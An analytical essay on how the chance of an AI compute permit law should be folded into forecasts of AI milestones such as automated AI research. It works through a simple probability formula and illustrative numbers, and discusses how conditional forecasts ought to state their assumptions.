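A permit law delays a milestone only if it takes effect before AI reaches it, so a forecaster should weight the delay by the chance that the law takes effect in time. In an illustrative example, a law that would cause a one-year delay makes the average forecast date about 15 days later if the milestone will probably come by 2028, and at least 47 days later if it will probably come in 2030 or after.

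### The formula

The calculation needs three quantities:

- **T** is the date when AI would reach the milestone if nobody slowed its development.
- **L** is the date when a permit law takes force. If no government adopts one, L never comes.
- **D** is the delay that the law causes.

AI reaches the milestone at T + D if L comes before T, and at T otherwise. For example, if AI would automate AI research in June 2028 and a permit law takes effect in January 2029, the law can't change that date, however strict it is.

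Nobody knows T or L, so a forecast has to give probabilities. If P stands for "the probability that", the chance that AI has reached the milestone by some date t is:

P(reached by t) = P(T ≤ t and L ≥ T) + P(T + D ≤ t and L < T)

The first term covers futures in which no law takes effect in time, so the original date stands. The second term covers futures in which a law takes effect first, so AI reaches the milestone by t only if T is at least D earlier than t. The sum is the unconditional forecast. A forecast that assumes no slowdown gives only P(T ≤ t).

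Subtracting one forecast from the other shows how much the law changes:

P(T ≤ t) − P(reached by t) = P(t − D < T ≤ t and L < T)

With a one-year delay, the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2029 falls only by the chance that it would otherwise have come during 2029, with a law already in force. If the delay is the same in every case, the average date moves by:

Average shift = D × P(L < T)

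### A worked example

The numbers in this table are illustrative. The near forecast gives a 50 percent chance of a milestone in 2027, while the distant forecast gives an 80 percent chance that it comes in 2030 or later. Each of the last two columns shows one forecast's chance for that year multiplied by the chance that a law is already in force.

| Year of T | Near forecast | Distant forecast | Law in force at start of year | Law first, near | Law first, distant |
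|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2028 | 20% | 5% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 2029 | 10% | 10% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2030 or later | 20% | 80% | 15% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | – | 4.2% | 12.9% |

The law therefore comes first in about 4 percent of cases under the near forecast and 13 percent under the distant one. A one-year delay moves the averages by:

0.042 × 365 ≈ 15 days

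0.129 × 365 ≈ 47 days

The 15-day delay is an average over about 96 cases in 100 where the law changes nothing and four where it delays the milestone by a full year. The median of the near forecast doesn't move, because half of the probability falls in 2027, when no law is in force. The chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2029 drops from 80 to 79.2 percent.

Given these inputs, both results are lower bounds. The last row uses the chance of a law at the start of 2030 for all later milestones, although a milestone in 2036 would leave six more years to pass one. If the chance for that row averaged 40 percent instead of 15, the law would come first in 9 percent of cases under the near forecast and 33 percent under the distant one, and the averages would move by 34 and 120 days respectively. The table also leaves out laws that take effect partway through a year, shortly before the milestone.

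On the other hand, 15 percent is a high estimate. Prediction markets and related forecasts suggested a 5 to 13 percent chance that any of the three governments would enact a permit law before 2030, and a law can take effect long after it is enacted. Scaling the column down proportionally so that it ends at 5 percent would move the averages by only 5 and 16 days.

### How long the delay would be

The average shift depends as much on D as on the chance of a law, and estimates of D vary even more than estimates of that chance. The AI Futures Project's researchers expect a tight cap on research compute to cause a delay of about a year. Their simulation of a postponed pretraining run implied that a six-month permit might cause a delay of 9 to 13 days. A 13-day delay would move the near forecast by about half a day.

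A much longer delay is possible if progress depends mainly on computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete. In that model, halving the growth rate of training compute also halves the growth rate of task length, which can delay a milestone by years. As a partial test, the paper compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both families, the logarithm of task length rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute.

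A permit could have that effect if approvals held up every generation of models. Suppose a company completes a larger run every six months and can't apply for the next permit until the current run ends. If approval took six months, the time between generations would double and the growth rate would halve. Each remaining year of progress would then take two years, so the delay would equal the time between L and T. For example, a law that took effect five years before the milestone would delay it by five years.

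If that is right, a fixed D understates the effect of an early law and may overstate the effect of a late one. But the result holds only if better training methods also arrive more slowly when compute grows more slowly, and in the AI Futures Project's simulations, software progress depends much less on compute growth.

A strict government measure could also come before the milestone without delaying it. Jurkovic's *orienting to 3 year agi timelines* describes a scenario in which the US government imposes oversight "bordering on nationalization" in late 2026. Progress continues at a similar pace because the government is racing other nuclear powers. In that scenario, L comes before T, but D is close to zero.

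### If faster progress brings the law forward

The table multiplies the chance of a milestone by the chance of a law, which is correct only if the two are independent, and they probably aren't. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI expects that AI development may one day accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace" it. In Jurkovic's story, the government takes control of the companies around the time they build AI that can do nearly all remote work. If governments respond to what AI can do, an early T is likely to come with an early L.

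But an earlier law helps only if lawmaking speeds up more than AI progress does. Suppose something alarms Congress when the milestone is two years away, and a law takes 11 months, as the 1962 drug amendments did after the thalidomide disaster. The law would take effect 13 months before the milestone. If AI progress tripled in speed, the two years would shrink to eight months, and the same law would take effect three months after the milestone.

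When the AI Futures Project argued that the US government could make companies slow down immediately, a commenter on its blog replied that no existing law allows it and that passing one would take too long for the timelines under discussion. This is a strong objection to relying on Congress if the milestone comes in 2027, but it is much weaker if the alarm comes from an early accident rather than from the last stages of progress, because the milestone could then still be years away.

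The table's chances of a law should already include the possibility of an accident, but a forecaster should raise them if one happens. If the 15 percent rose to 24 percent, and the figures for earlier years rose in proportion, the shift in the near forecast would grow from 15 days to about 25.

### Runs that the law would miss

The formula treats any law in force before T as causing the full delay, but the law might not apply to the decisive run. That run could be below the usual American threshold, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models were. If there were only an even chance that it needed a permit, the 15 days would fall to about 8. A law might also exempt runs already in progress. To delay the decisive run, it would then have to take effect before that run began, possibly months before T.

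The law also has to bind whichever developer would reach the milestone first. A British permit law probably wouldn't. An American law would bind the current leaders, but it could delay the milestone worldwide only until a developer outside its reach caught up:

Worldwide delay = the smaller of D and the lead over the nearest developer outside the law

If American companies lead China by six months, slowing them by a year would delay the milestone by six months, and the shift in the near forecast would fall from 15 days to about 8. The shift might be somewhat larger, because Chinese developers may copy or steal American methods and would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

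Companies may also slow down before any law requires it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic, besides delaying pretraining by six weeks, is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. A permit would add less delay if a company had already chosen to wait. If a 60-day approval began at the same time as a six-week voluntary wait, it would add only 18 days.

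However, voluntary slowdowns also give lawmakers more time. If the companies slowed down enough to move every date in the near forecast a year later, the chance that the law comes first would be:

0.50 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.08 + 0.30 × 0.15 ≈ 0.07

That is up from about 4 percent, even though the chance of a law in any given year is the same. Company pacing and legislation can therefore reinforce each other, unless lawmakers decide that pacing makes a law unnecessary.

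### The case against leaving regulation out

Critics of conditional forecasts argue that these forecasts may omit the largest factor. Governments have tightly restricted other powerful technologies, including nuclear power and human cloning, and many scientists have refused to work on some of them. AI might be easier to restrict than most technologies if it needs enormous amounts of computing power, because advanced chips come from a few factories that governments can easily find. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no slowdown would look badly wrong, even if its technical reasoning had been sound.

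By the formula, a 20-year delay would move the average by about 10 months under the near forecast (0.042 × 20 years) and by 2.6 years under the distant one. Those are large errors, but a permit system would be very unlikely to cause a delay that long. That would take something more like a ban or a treaty. Even a 20-year delay would leave the median of the near forecast unchanged.

Jurkovic's post is a rare source on how much a broader set of disruptions can shift a forecast. Its median for AI that could do 95 percent of 2022's remote work was the end of 2027. In the comments, Jurkovic put the median for superintelligence at around mid-2029, "largely due to" possibilities such as treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. These are different milestones, but Jurkovic also expected AI to meet almost every definition of very capable AI soon after it automated AI research. Much of the 18-month gap therefore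 seems to come from disruptions. It is far longer than 15 days, mostly because those disruptions include many events besides a permit law.

*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how long widespread adoption will lag behind the arrival of very capable AI. It attributes much of the chance of a lag longer than three years to regulation. But rules that keep AI out of hospitals or law firms could cause that lag without delaying any training runs. A forecaster who includes regulation therefore has to decide which kind of law affects which milestone.

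### Who needs which forecast

People usually defend conditional forecasts by saying that policymakers need them. Suppose engineers tell a town council that a flood is unlikely because they expect the council to build a levee. If the council relies on that forecast, it may decide not to build the levee. A forecast of dangerous AI has the same problem if it assumes that governments will respond in time.

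This defence is right for anyone who decides whether the slowdown happens. A member of Congress voting on a permit bill needs one forecast without the law and another with it. The difference between them is D. The 15-day average is nearly useless to that member, because the vote helps determine whether the bill becomes law. Gould and Bostock compare forecasts with and without Amodei's proposed waiting period. Amodei had written in September that an extra "year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day waiting period would add about four months.

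The defence fails for people who have to take the politics as given. An investor, a student choosing a degree, a charity planning a project for 2029 and anyone placing a bet all need to know what will happen, including what governments will do. Jurkovic gave the mid-2029 figure to someone who was proposing a bet on superintelligence, and who later suggested terms under which $10,000 would change hands depending on whether it arrived by the end of 2029. Under those terms, Jurkovic would lose the money whether a treaty or a technical failure delayed superintelligence past that date.

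Many people are in between. A British minister can influence British law but has to treat American law as given, so needs a forecast that assumes no new British rule and includes every likely American one. Campaigners, who have a small influence on many governments, can use a conditional forecast to show why a slowdown might matter and an unconditional one to judge how much time they are likely to have. Jurkovic uses the conditional forecast from November to argue that most nontechnical people working on AI safety should switch to work that could pay off within 6 to 12 months. That is sensible if a slowdown any later would come too late, but someone whose project pays off in 2029 should first ask how likely the milestone is to still be ahead then.

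Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and treats collective action by companies or governments as a separate reason for later dates. He advises against plans that need time beyond 2027 and plans that fail if the crucial events come after it. This is good advice for people who can't tell which forecast applies to them, because a plan that works in both cases depends less on predicting the politics.

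### Stating the condition

Forecasters should state a forecast's condition wherever they give its date, including in titles and charts, because readers can't correct for a condition they don't see. Lifland and colleagues state theirs in the opening paragraphs of the November forecast, but a reader who sees only the title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", will take the forecast as unconditional.

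A forecast should also define in advance what counts as a slowdown, so that no one can use a minor delay to excuse a missed prediction. If SAR hadn't arrived by 2028, a forecaster could cite Anthropic's six-week delay and say the forecast's condition wasn't met, even though that delay probably set SAR back by only a few days. A clear definition would set a minimum, such as any law, agreement or company decision that delays the milestone by more than three months. It would also name the exact milestone. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capable system from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A law passed between the two would be too late to delay the first but could still delay the second.

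The word "if" needs care as well. Suppose that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that AI would reach the milestone by 2030 only if progress is fast. A law prevents this in 30 percent of the fast futures, and no law passes in the slow ones. If governments chose never to act, the chance of the milestone would be 50 percent. But among the futures in which no law happens to pass, it would be:

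0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.50) ≈ 0.41

The figure is lower because the absence of a law is a sign that progress was slow. A legislator needs the 50 percent figure because it describes the result of doing nothing. A forecaster who means this figure should write "if governments take no action" rather than "if no law passes", which could refer to either.

Finally, the forecaster should publish the chance that the condition fails and the likely delay, so readers can calculate the unconditional forecast. With the illustrative numbers for the near forecast, a full statement might read: "If governments take no action, there is a 50 percent chance of SAR by the end of 2027 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2029. There is about a 4 percent chance that a permit law takes effect first and delays SAR by a year. Accounting for this leaves the 2027 figure unchanged and lowers the 2029 figure to 79 percent."
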